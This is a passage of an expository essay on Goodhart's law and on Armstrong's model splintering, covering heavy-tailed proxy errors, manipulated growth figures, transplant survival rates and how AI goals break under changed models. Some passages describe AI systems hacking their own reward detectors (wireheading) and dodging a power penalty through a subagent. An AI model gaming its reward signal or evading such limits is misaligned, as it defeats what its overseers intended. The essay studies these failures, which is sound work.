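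El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an error that is independent of it. For this set-up, the table shows the average goal among the selected cases under three kinds of error. All three errors average one third and have a similar spread. The power-law error is always above 0.2, and it exceeds any larger number x with probability (0.2/x)^2.5.

| Share of cases kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
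|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.8% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

With normal errors, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. With exponential errors, the goal stops improving at 0.72. With power-law errors, it falls back almost to 0.50, the average the employer would get by picking at random. The power-law proxy gives the best result of the three when she keeps 12%, so a trial with a modest cut-off would not have revealed the problem.

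Comparing an ideal applicant (G = 1) with a hopeless one (G = 0) shows why. At a cut-off of 2, the ideal applicant needs an error of at least 1 to pass, and the hopeless one needs at least 2. Under the power law, the larger error is 5.7 times rarer. At a cut-off of 11, they need errors of at least 10 and 11, and the larger is only 1.3 times rarer. Almost everyone who passes such a high cut-off has had a very large error, which is nearly as likely to happen to a hopeless applicant as to an ideal one. With exponential errors, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, so raising a cut-off that is already above 1 doesn't change the mix of applicants who pass.

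Kwa and colleagues prove two general results of this kind for selection by a cut-off. Both assume that the error is independent of the goal and that the goal has a finite average:

- If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal returns to its unselected average as the cut-off rises. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The error has to be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
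- If the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t rises, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit.

"Catastrophic" is a little strong for the first result, because the outcome is no worse than not selecting at all, though it is much worse than moderate selection would have achieved. The labels also vary between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case "strong" because the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the selected cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "strong" only if the expected goal goes to its minimum, and they list an independent heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed goal as "weak".

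Whether a proxy fails under strong selection depends on how the tails of the goal and the error compare. When both follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the proxy becomes almost perfect if the goal has the heavier tail, but its correlation with the goal turns negative if the error has the heavier tail. The failure may not start until selection is very strong. In one of their examples, where the error varies 256 times less than the goal, the strong effect appears only when about one candidate in four million passes.

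El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. For a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least 14%. The rule rests on approximations for small errors and can be far too strict when errors are larger. The power-law proxy in the table has a correlation of about 0.70 with the goal, so the rule would forbid any selection, yet keeping the top 12% raises the average goal from 0.50 to 0.82.

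### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, and Kwa and colleagues say that real errors seem to violate this assumption. If the largest errors tend to occur where the goal's value is low, strong selection can lead to a lower value than no selection would.

Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which the goal averages 1 and is never negative, and the heavy-tailed error tends to be large when the goal is small. As the cut-off m rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. If the smallest possible error is 1, the expected goal at a cut-off of 100 is about 1/10,000 for b = 3 and about 1/1,000,000 for b = 4. The lighter tail lowers the expected goal more, which is the opposite of what the results on independent errors would suggest.

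El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so the usual checks would find nothing wrong with the proxy. Its only flaw is that the error has a slightly thicker tail where the goal is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit, because the highest proxy values come increasingly from cases where the goal is lowest.

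Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome either. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy values then come almost entirely from cases where the goal lies between −1 and 1, because only those cases have errors. The expected goal therefore never gets far above 1, even though the goal has no upper limit.

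El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a less abstract case, generating 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm that recommends content to a user. They chose among the versions using a measure that underestimated how easily the content would shift the user's preferences. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, the version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about practice. The size of the loss is due in large part to their formula for satisfaction, which gives 100,000 points to a single recommendation that matches the user's preference exactly, so one near-perfect match can decide the ranking.

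### Can anyone check the tails in advance?

The error is the difference between the proxy and a goal that nobody can measure directly, so the tail of the error's distribution is hard to observe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that people cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that harm under strong pressure is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. The first claim is well supported when the goal is as hard to state as "what people really want". The second claim has weaker support because the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing which family applies is not evidence that it is a harmful one.

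Kwa and colleagues, writing about reward models (learned functions that score an AI system's outputs), argue that if the proxy is light-tailed, its error probably is too. In principle, the goal and the error could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out, but they consider this unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that it may happen in practice. A measure can be light-tailed while the goal has a long tail of disasters, and every disaster the measure misses is then a huge error. For instance, scores on a hiring test may run from 0 to 100, but a recruit who burns down the factory does far more harm than 100 points' worth of skill could make up for, and the employer can learn nothing about that tail by studying the scores.

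### Causal: raising the proxy instead of finding it high

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. *Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a way to recognise it: the problem goes away if one looks for cases where the proxy is already high instead of making it high. In its example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up the sport. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways in which an intervention can break the relation:

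- **Shared cause.** Some factor X raises both the goal and the proxy, and the regulator sets X. What remains of the relation comes only from the separate errors in each.
- **Intermediary.** The goal affects X, which affects the proxy, and the regulator sets X. The proxy can rise while the goal stays where it was.
- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

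The shared-cause case shows again that a proxy can lose its correlation with the goal while the goal improves. Let the goal be G = X + e and the proxy be M = X + f, where X has a variance of 3 and the two independent errors each have a variance of 1. The correlation between G and M is 0.75. If a training programme brings everyone up to the highest level of X, the average of G rises. Only the errors still vary, so the correlation drops to zero and the proxy becomes useless for choosing among these people.

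With an intermediary or a manipulated metric, more pressure raises the proxy without changing the goal, so the proxy becomes a worse estimate of the goal and the effort is wasted. An intervention can also damage the goal directly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one place will slow the wind, so the last ones may add little.

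Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect needs no uncertainty or misunderstanding, because the action itself changes the relation. Mateusz, in a post from Convergence Analysis, argues instead that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding how the intervention, the target and the measurement affect one another. On his view, someone who knew all the relevant facts could in principle work out the best action. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Manheim and Garrabrant also attribute causal failures to missing causal knowledge or a lack of foresight. A planner who knew that windmills slow the wind would still see the old relation break, but would have allowed for it.

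### Adversarial: someone else has a stake in the proxy

The fourth mechanism needs a second agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. Aspiring professional basketball players may simply lie about their height. The agent does not have to falsify anything, though, and may do no more than select. Manheim and Garrabrant's model for this, which they name after Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's, has one metric for the regulator (R) and one for the agent (A):

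M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

X is the error in the regulator's metric. The agent knows which metric the regulator will use and gets to select first.

For example, suppose a recruitment agency screens applicants before an employer sees them, and wants to place its own favourites. Some applicants have a knack for written tests, which raises their scores without making them better at the job. The agency forwards only favourites who test well and non-favourites who test badly. If all four combinations are equally common among applicants, half the people on the list are favourites, the same share as in the whole pool, so the list looks fair. The employer then hires the high scorers. If all the applicants are equally skilled, everyone she hires is a favourite, even though the agency hasn't changed any scores.

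In other cases the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. The reward adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal, and the agent looks for the easiest way to raise the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a story about colonial India that they treat as possibly untrue. In the story, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. The breeders raised the metric through a cause that the authorities had ignored. An agent can also respond to an incentive by selection alone, which they call a non-causal cobra effect.

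How much the goal is harmed depends on what the agent wants and can do. Stricter selection by the regulator may make the agent's task easier because, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out, an adversary can manipulate the few cases with extreme proxy values more easily than all the cases. If only the top 1% of applicants get hired, the agency has to prepare very few people.

### Growth figures and night-time lights

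Voters, lenders and aid donors judge governments by growth figures that the governments themselves publish. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared these figures with satellite records of night-time light to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. Night-time light increases with economic activity and is hard for governments to falsify.

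The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, and uses the Freedom in the World index to distinguish democracies from autocracies. Martinez estimated by what percentage reported GDP rises when night-time light grows by 1%. If all governments reported honestly, and light tracked activity equally well everywhere, that percentage should not depend on the political system. It was higher in autocracies. The main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, reporting 2.7% when true growth is 2%. Over 21 years, an economy growing by 2% a year would become 52% larger but appear to have become 75% larger.

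Light is also a proxy, and an autocracy's growth might produce less light for innocent reasons, such as a different mix of industries. Martinez found that the gap remained after he allowed for many such differences. A 2018 draft of his paper also reports that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate at these times, so the pattern is harder to explain innocently. The 35% is an average across autocracies and can't show that any particular government lied.

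In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is metric manipulation by a second agent. If G is true growth, the exaggeration itself does not lower it. More pressure only makes the published figure a worse estimate, although people who believe the figure may make bad decisions. Light remains informative because hardly anyone has had a reason to manipulate it. If donors began to pay for brighter nights, governments could inflate the measure by leaving street lamps on.

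### A transplant programme's survival rate

Transplant programmes face a similar incentive, because regulators and patients judge them partly by the share of patients alive a year after surgery. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a heart transplant programme in New Jersey had kept alive a patient with severe brain damage out of concern for its one-year survival rate.

Suppose a programme performs 40 transplants in a year, and five of the patients die within twelve months. Its one-year survival rate is 87.5%. If a sixth patient dies on day 364, the rate drops to 85%, but if he dies on day 366, it stays at 87.5%. The programme may therefore be strongly tempted to keep him on life support for those two days, even if he will never wake up, because doing so keeps its rate 2.5 percentage points higher.

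The one-year survival rate after a heart transplant is normally a reasonable proxy for good surgery, because most patients who live that long have benefited from the transplant. Prolonging a patient's life just to pass the one-year mark raises the rate without any such benefit, and it can harm the patient if doctors or relatives would otherwise have chosen differently. A programme could also raise its rate through a non-causal cobra effect, by turning away risky patients who might have gained years of life from a new heart.

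### Are all four really Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to the essay, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. Suppose taller players are better on average at every height. Height was an imperfect guide to ability before anyone selected on it and is no worse among the very tall, so it has not stopped being a good measure. According to the response, the correlation coefficient is usually lower when the range of values is narrower, but the essay probably didn't mean this. The response suggests reserving the law for failures that go beyond the error expected from any imperfect correlation.

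Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of this, noting that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional effect by far the most benign of the four and the adversarial effect the main mechanism behind the original law. Mateusz's definition also supports the critic, because it counts something as a Goodhart failure only if people who learned how things turned out would see that they should have acted differently. Noise that is simply added to the target does not change which action is best, so it causes no failure under this definition.

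The objection holds for the formula as Manheim and Garrabrant wrote it, with normal noise, but it depends on the goal continuing to rise with the proxy. Independent noise can also be heavy-tailed, and with the power-law error in the table, the average goal fell from 0.82 to 0.52 as selection became stricter. The advice in *Goodhart Taxonomy* to choose the option with the highest proxy value would be wrong there. It is unclear whether to call such a case regressional, because the error is pure noise, or extremal, because the goal stops rising with the proxy only at high values. Either way, the proxy really fails, and a rule excluding all noise from Goodhart's law would leave this failure out.

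The response also argues that "adversarial" is too broad. It suggests separating, among other things, incentives that reward the wrong outcome most from incentives that go wrong only locally, such as a tax of 10% on incomes up to some threshold and 15% on the whole of any higher income, which gives people near the threshold a reason to earn less. It also suggests a possible separate category for agents who corrupt the information the regulator receives, such as executives who inflate reported earnings to collect bonuses.

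Manheim replied that the joint paper had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others and in need of further work, and that he had since tried to classify cases with several agents. In his view, every failure that involves several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, but is caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination among the agents. This answers much of the complaint, since "adversarial" then describes who is putting pressure on the proxy and why, while the other labels describe how the proxy fails. An employer who knows that an agency has gamed a hiring test still doesn't know whether it coached the applicants or merely chose which ones to send.

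## What happens to a goal when the concepts it is stated in come apart?

Most concepts that people use to state goals combine several features that usually occur together. "Honour" once covered reputation, keeping one's word, chastity, revenge and the right to go first. People could treat honour as a single thing in a society where a person who had one of these usually had the others. Someone trying to increase people's honour today would have to decide which of them to increase. The goal itself has become unclear, as it did with death after the invention of the ventilator, whereas the goal stayed fairly clear when Irish GDP stopped tracking living standards.

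Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, named this problem *model splintering* in *Generalised models*, a series of posts he began in 2020. He and Rebecca Gorman later separated four ideas they had been grouping together. Their definitions use two terms. A *world-model* is whatever a person or machine uses to describe and predict the world, and a *reward function* is a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes a system should seek.

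- **Model splintering** happens when features and concepts that are valid in one world-model break down in the move to another.
- **Value splintering** happens when model splintering makes a goal, preference or reward function invalid.
- **Concept extrapolation** means extending a feature or concept from one world-model to another.
- **Value extrapolation** is concept extrapolation applied to a goal, preference or reward function.

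A concept can survive a change of world-model. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong says that physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity but is clearly continuous with the earlier one. The concept of temperature has split into two, a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. A goal such as "keep Grandmother warm" could refer to either, and the difference matters if she has a fever and feels cold in a hot room.

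Armstrong expects happiness to splinter. His follow-up post *Reward splintering for AI design* describes happiness as a label for a bundle of correlated features, including joy, certain brain chemicals, genuine smiles and saying "I am happy" in surveys. The bundle also includes features so constant that hardly anyone mentions them, such as being a biological creature with a continuous identity. If technology separated these features, people would have to decide which ones they had wanted when they said they wanted happiness.

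### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong describes a model by three things, {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses, such as the pressure in a room or the colour of an object. E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to be valid, and each environment is a combination of feature values. Until now, E has stood for the reference conditions, which is a similar use because both mark out where someone has grounds to trust a relation. Q is a probability distribution that connects some facts with others. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment is in E₁, given that it is in E₂.

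For the employer with the hiring test, F could be score and skill, E the kinds of applicant she has seen, and Q the positive correlation between score and skill. Physics, weather forecasts and medical diagnosis all fit the same format. Q can be used to predict the future or to link a present symptom to a past infection.

A *refinement* is a new model {F*, E*, Q*} that covers at least as much as the old one and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong compares the two with a map q from some of the new environments, E₀*, to the old ones. Each old environment must correspond to one or more new ones. If the employer starts to record language skills as well, q drops the language result, so many types of applicant in the new model correspond to one type in her old model.

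Splitting one environment into many doesn't necessarily harm a goal. Armstrong's example is the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas in the same way for every gas. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it allows for differences between molecules, so Armstrong's refined model adds a feature, the volume that a mole (a standard number) of the molecules takes up.

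According to the ideal gas law, one mole of gas at 0 °C in a 22.4-litre tank has a pressure of 1 atmosphere. The van der Waals equation gives a result within 1% of that for both nitrogen and carbon dioxide. For the same mole in a one-litre bottle, the ideal law gives 22.4 atmospheres for either gas, while the van der Waals equation gives about 22.0 for nitrogen and 19.8 for carbon dioxide. If an engineer wants to keep the pressure below 20 atmospheres, the bottle of carbon dioxide meets this goal according to the van der Waals equation but not the ideal law. A pressure gauge could show whether it does. Both models include pressure, so the engineer's goal is just as clear when their predictions differ.

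### Red cubes and blue eggs

Carrying a reward function R from the old model to the new one requires a new function R* that gives the same scores wherever the old model applied. Armstrong calls R* a *refactoring* of R if

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E₀*

Under the equation, R* can give any score to environments that have no counterpart in the old model. Armstrong illustrates this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety writer, about a factory that handles red cubes and blue eggs.

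Suppose a sorting machine trains on 50 red cubes and 50 blue eggs. The person training it thinks only about colour and rewards it for counting the red objects. The machine can also detect shape. "Count red objects" and "count cubes" both give 50 in training, so both are refactorings of the original reward. The factory then receives 100 new objects, some of which combine colour and shape in new ways:

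| Object | Number | Score for "count red" | Score for "count cubes" | Score for "twice red minus cube" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red egg | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue cube | 20 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue egg | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

The rules "count red" and "count cubes" give different results for 30 objects, the 10 red eggs and the 20 blue cubes. Their totals differ by only 10 because the red eggs partly offset the blue cubes. With 20 red eggs, both totals would be 60, even though the rules would give different results for 40 objects. Comparing totals is therefore a poor way to check whether two versions of a goal still match.

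The last column shows that there are many more refactorings. Any weighted sum of "red" and "cube" matches the original reward in training if the weights add up to 1, even if one is negative. A machine that had learned "twice red minus cube" would have had a perfect record in training, yet it would avoid blue cubes.

A flawed reward can keep working outside training. Armstrong considers a reward that adds 1 if an object is a cube, ½ if it is smooth and ½ if it does not glow, and subtracts 1 if it is red. In the original factory, red cubes are smooth and dark while blue eggs are furry and glow, so a red cube scores 1 and a blue egg scores 0, as they should. If the machine can detect only that an object is red, it can still infer the other features and predict a score of 1, despite the wrong sign for colour. The flaw does harm only when the features stop occurring together, as in a furry, glowing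 red egg, which would score −1.

According to Armstrong, a refinement *splinters* a reward function if the function has no unique natural refactoring in the new model. There may be no natural candidate, or there may be several that give different values, as "count red" and "count cubes" do for the new objects. He extends the definition to features by treating each one as a reward function that depends only on whether the feature is present. A refinement splinters a model if it splinters at least one of the model's features. For example, special relativity splinters Newtonian mechanics because it splinters total rest mass.

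The machine's ability to detect shape does not by itself cause splintering. As long as the factory handles only red cubes and blue eggs, the new model can describe a blue cube but gives it a probability of zero, and all refactorings give the same result for every object that occurs. A finer description of colour also causes no splintering if all the cubes are red or reddish-purple and all the eggs are blue or bluish-purple.

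The order in which a system revises its model can hide a splintering. Suppose a different machine sees only colour, both in training and when the 100 mixed objects arrive, so it keeps counting red objects. If it later acquires a shape detector, "count red" still has an obvious meaning, so neither step seems to splinter anything. But comparing the newest model with the training data shows that the trainer might have wanted cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends checking for splintering against the model of the training environment rather than the most recent version of the goal.

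### What makes a refactoring natural?

Without the word "natural", almost any new experience would splinter almost any goal. Suppose the factory receives one more ordinary red cube. "Count red objects" and "count red objects except for this one" both fit all of the machine's training, but they disagree about the new cube, which nobody would hesitate to count. Someone could construct a rule like the second for any addition to the training data, even another few seconds in the same factory.

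The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this difficulty with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone does not show which word to use to predict the colour of the next one.

Armstrong excludes such rules by requiring a natural refactoring to be simple, and he allows small differences between refactorings. He admits that the definition is full of caveats and "weaselly terms", and it provides no measure of simplicity. One possible measure is the length of the shortest program that computes a rule, but that length depends on which features are basic. In a language with basic words for "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" needs a date. Armstrong gives the example that the result can depend on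 whether a model records temperature itself or its distance from some standard value.

Deciding which differences are small enough to ignore also takes judgement. In one of Armstrong's variants, the environments contain about a billion red cubes, a trillion blue eggs and a single red cube with fur. "Count red" and "count smooth" disagree about that one object, so under a strict definition the reward has splintered. He suggests measuring how much the reward has splintered instead of asking only whether it has. For most purposes one object in a trillion hardly matters, though it might matter if the object were a nuclear reactor.

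Filan supports the point about naturalness with a less artificial example. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so almost every day is unprecedented in that respect. If a person has always wanted a high bank balance, the evidence is consistent both with her wanting it to stay high and with her wanting it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards.

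Armstrong agrees that splintering in this sense happens constantly. He argues that the possible extensions of human values keep multiplying while the acceptable ones do not. A preference that flips for no reason is penalised for its complexity, but he tells Filan that he isn't "counting on complexity costs to be the things that save us". He relies more on the facts that people's other values don't behave this way and that people would tend to say no if asked whether they wanted their preferences to reverse when the blockchain reached a certain length.

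That seems a sensible answer for bank balances, but it means that deciding whether a goal has splintered requires knowing what the goal's owner is like, as well as knowing F, E and Q. One reader of Armstrong's original post gave an example where the rule that looks gerrymandered is the correct one. The factory manager keeps one red cube and one blue egg in a display case for visitors, and a sorting robot should leave them alone. "Sort every object except those two" is no simpler than the rule about the extra cube. The robot can tell the difference only if its model includes display cases and what people use them for.

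### An earlier account of the problem

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes what happens when an agent replaces its *ontology*, the set of states and objects it uses to model the world. For example, programmers might give an agent that believes in classical physics the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not mention them at all. De Blanc calls this a crisis because the agent cannot evaluate any plan until it translates its goal into the new ontology.

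His solution is to map each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one and give it that state's value. If U is the utility function on the old states and φ is the map, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The map can be uncertain, in which case the agent uses the average utility of the old states s might correspond to. De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map in the opposite direction. With a good pair of maps, one can translate a state from either model into the other, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back with little error. The two models should also make similar predictions about what the agent will see.

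De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a computer search ten times, and it found a map between the old cells and the new ones that matches the two ends with near certainty. The map matches the new second cell with the old second cell and the new fourth with the old third. It matches the new middle cell with each of the old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right end.

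De Blanc's method differs from Armstrong's approach when a goal becomes ambiguous. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell from the left, which in the short corridor was also the second from the right. In the long corridor, the first description picks out the middle cell and the second picks out the fourth, so the goal has two simple refactorings that disagree. De Blanc's map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. The middle cell gets this value because it resembles both of the old inner cells, not because the agent has noticed the ambiguity. His method always returns a utility function, whereas Armstrong's definition is meant to detect when there is more than one reasonable choice.

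De Blanc presented his method as a start, describing it as ad hoc, limited to models with a finite number of states and impractical for large ones. He also suggested that programmers might give the agent a range of possible ontologies and translate its utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. Armstrong prefers to deal with each change of ontology when it happens, because a list drawn up in advance may leave out the one that turns out to be needed, and most of the work would go into worlds the agent never encounters.

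### The same splintering can have different causes

You cannot tell from a splintered goal alone why the features stopped occurring together. The ten red eggs in the table may have come from a new supplier, which would be a change in conditions. But if the machine earns a reward for every red object and has access to a pot of paint, it might have painted ten blue eggs red, which would be a result of optimisation pressure. Both cases produce the same objects and the same disagreement between "count red" and "count cubes", but finding a different supplier would not stop the machine from painting eggs.

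Armstrong and Gorman describe a system that is rewarded for lowering the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors around the world. As long as the detectors work, the same actions serve a goal of low readings and a goal of low carbon dioxide. If the system hacks the detectors, it can get low readings without lowering carbon dioxide. AI safety researchers call this *wireheading*, which means that a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of bringing about what the signal was supposed to measure. Dust in the detectors could also make the readings wrong, without any optimisation.

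Optimisation pressure can also separate properties that a concept normally groups together, without any tampering with sensors. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed limiting an AI system's power by penalising changes in its ability to achieve other goals. In typical situations, this ability is a good indication of power. Armstrong managed, with some difficulty, to construct a situation in which a system could get around the penalty by using a subagent. Such situations might hardly ever arise by chance, but an optimiser that gains from avoiding the penalty has a reason to look for them.

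Some failures under optimisation pressure involve no splintering. The employer who hires the top 1% on a noisy test will be disappointed because their scores overstate their skill, but her model has not changed. She can still describe the applicants with the same features, and the relation between score and skill is the one she already knew. She also has no doubt about what "skill" means. Splintering therefore does not correspond to either of the two causes.

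Whether the goal was ever precise, a question also raised by brain death, matters to Armstrong because the answer affects what a system should do next. Anyone who wanted less carbon dioxide would immediately reject low readings from hacked detectors, so the system only needs more information from them. But perhaps nobody yet has an answer to whether a being without a continuous identity could be happy, in which case asking more people would not supply one. Both problems, a misleading proxy and an imprecise goal, can arise from either changed conditions or optimisation pressure. No optimisation pressure was involved when chest drains stopped being a reliable sign of collapsed lungs and misled the pneumothorax detector, and doctors had no doubt that they wanted to find collapsed lungs.

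In a footnote, Armstrong and Gorman accept that many of these cases can also be described as ones where the concepts stay the same and the correlation between them breaks. For the carbon dioxide detectors, that is the ordinary description of a broken proxy. The vocabulary of splintering is more useful when the broken correlation was part of what made the goal coherent, as it was for honour. *Concept extrapolation key posts* describes model splintering as a problem with almost all methods for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But Armstrong himself warned in 2020 that "cure-alls cure nothing", and a label that fits almost every failure is not much help in finding the cause of a particular one.

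### Is meeting a new case the same as revising a model?

Armstrong links model splintering to out-of-distribution behaviour, but the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman thinks the link is weak. He imagines an image classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by colour. If someone then shows it white cats and black dogs, it is out of distribution, but its features and probabilities stay the same, so it hasn't refined its model. Holtman suggests treating a move out of distribution as something that happens to a system, and splintering as something that a learning system does to itself. Alternatively, he would allow that splintering can have either cause.

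Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since lessons from one situation may help with the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. Designers might avoid strange inputs by improving the system's surroundings or having it detect when those surroundings change, but they would have to alter how the system learns to avoid dangerous revisions. He conceded that once the system is in trouble, the options, such as switching it off, might be much the same. Armstrong said he was most interested in what a system could do for itself when it suspected that it was out of distribution, preferably without anyone turning it off.

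On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong places the two situations on a continuum. At one end is the question of whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, and at the other is a change in fundamental physics. His formalism allows for this, because moving to a larger set of environments with the same features counts as a refinement. An observer can therefore describe the cats and dogs case as a splintering even if the classifier detects no change. But the formalism is not equally well developed at both ends of the continuum. In his slides on a later version, which uses category theory, Armstrong says that it handles changes of environment well, but he lists features as not well integrated and improvements to the model as not integrated. Features and model improvements are the parts that would describe a system revising its own model.

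Holtman's distinction is more useful than Armstrong's continuum for finding causes. The continuum is enough if we only need to know that a goal has become ambiguous, but to prevent that from happening again, we have to know whether the inputs or the system changed.

Holtman also proposes a way to keep a reward function from splintering. Designers would define it using only symbols that stand directly for sensor readings or motor commands, and the system would have to keep those symbols through every revision of its model. De Blanc had considered a similar approach and found it unsatisfactory. An agent whose goal depends only on its inputs has no ontological crisis, because its possible inputs stay the same when its ontology changes. But the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, for which a reward signal is only a proxy, and the agent may try to manipulate that signal.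 The proposal therefore protects the goal from changes in the model while making it easier to satisfy through tampering. For example, a reward defined by carbon dioxide readings would survive any revolution in chemistry, but a system could also earn it by hacking the detectors.

### Is splintering just underspecification?

Another reader asked Armstrong and Gorman how model splintering differs from *underspecification* in machine learning. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on the available data. "Count red" and "count cubes" are two such predictors. If splintering is only underspecification, the {F, E, Q} notation renames a problem that researchers already study.

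Armstrong's interview with AXRP contains a partial answer. He describes a simple task with pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a computer could use hundreds, because every curve in every digit is enough to get the labels right. If the system then sees many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful distinction is between upper and lower. If the new pictures instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful distinction is between left and right. The labels are the same in both cases, so the system can only learn from the unlabelled pictures which of the many possible ambiguities it now has to resolve.

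In the factory, the original training leaves open whether the goal concerns colour, shape, texture, glow or the metal inside. The 100 new objects separate colour from shape. If every new cube is smooth and every new egg is furry, the machine has no reason to check whether the trainer cared about shape or texture. Underspecification covers everything the training data left open, while splintering covers only the part that a particular change in the model has made important. The difference is real but modest, and Armstrong says the insight can be connected with earlier work in philosophy and computer science.

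Changes of ontology are harder to describe as underspecification, because the usual definition compares predictors that all work on the same kind of input. De Blanc's agent has to translate a goal about atoms into a model that may contain no atoms, so it has no obvious list of predictors to compare. Armstrong's formalism can also describe this kind of change, but he tells Filan that he doesn't know whether it is useful "except as a thinking tool". The formalism is so general that he finds it relatively easy to construct toy examples in which extending a concept works and others in which it fails. He expects experiments to be more useful than theory for finding out which kind human values resemble.

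## Can a concept be extended safely to conditions it was not made for?

People often extend a concept to new conditions without much trouble, as they did with death once surgeons could restart a stopped heart. Franklin and colleagues want AI systems to extend concepts the same way, keeping as much of the original meaning as possible. They imagine a police AI system that still equates a stopped heart with death, and so arrests heart transplant surgeons because it concludes that they killed their patients.

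Armstrong's proposals amount to a three-step procedure. First, a system detects that its goal has splintered, meaning that several reasonable versions of it now give different results. Next, it generates versions of the goal that all fit the old data. Finally, it chooses one of them or finds a course of action that does well under several.

### Detecting that a goal has splintered

A system can also detect that it is out of distribution by comparing a revised model with the training environment, as Armstrong recommends. For example, if the factory's sorting machine had a metal detector, it might find that all the red cubes in its training contained palladium, while many of the new ones contain vanadium.

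But most novelties, such as a new date, are harmless. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) therefore wants systems to recognise when they are out of distribution in a way that matters to people's values. This is harder than detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the system already needs some information about what people care about to determine that metal might matter and the date doesn't.

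### Asking, holding back or combining

The simplest way to choose is to ask someone. Human answers are slow and expensive, so Armstrong suggests asking only when the goal splinters and the candidates disagree.

A system can also be cautious, and some existing designs always are. A *quantiliser*, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring few per cent of its possible actions instead of taking the best one. Armstrong objects that such a design provides no way to choose that percentage. He would make a system more cautious the more its goal has splintered. Of the 100 new objects in the factory, the machine could sort the 40 red cubes and 30 blue eggs as usual and set aside the 30 on which "count red" and "count cubes" disagree.

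Setting objects aside is not always possible, and a system may need a rule for combining its candidates. Suppose a system has trained on videos of happy people. Its goal could be happy people on video or happy people in the world, and it has three plans:

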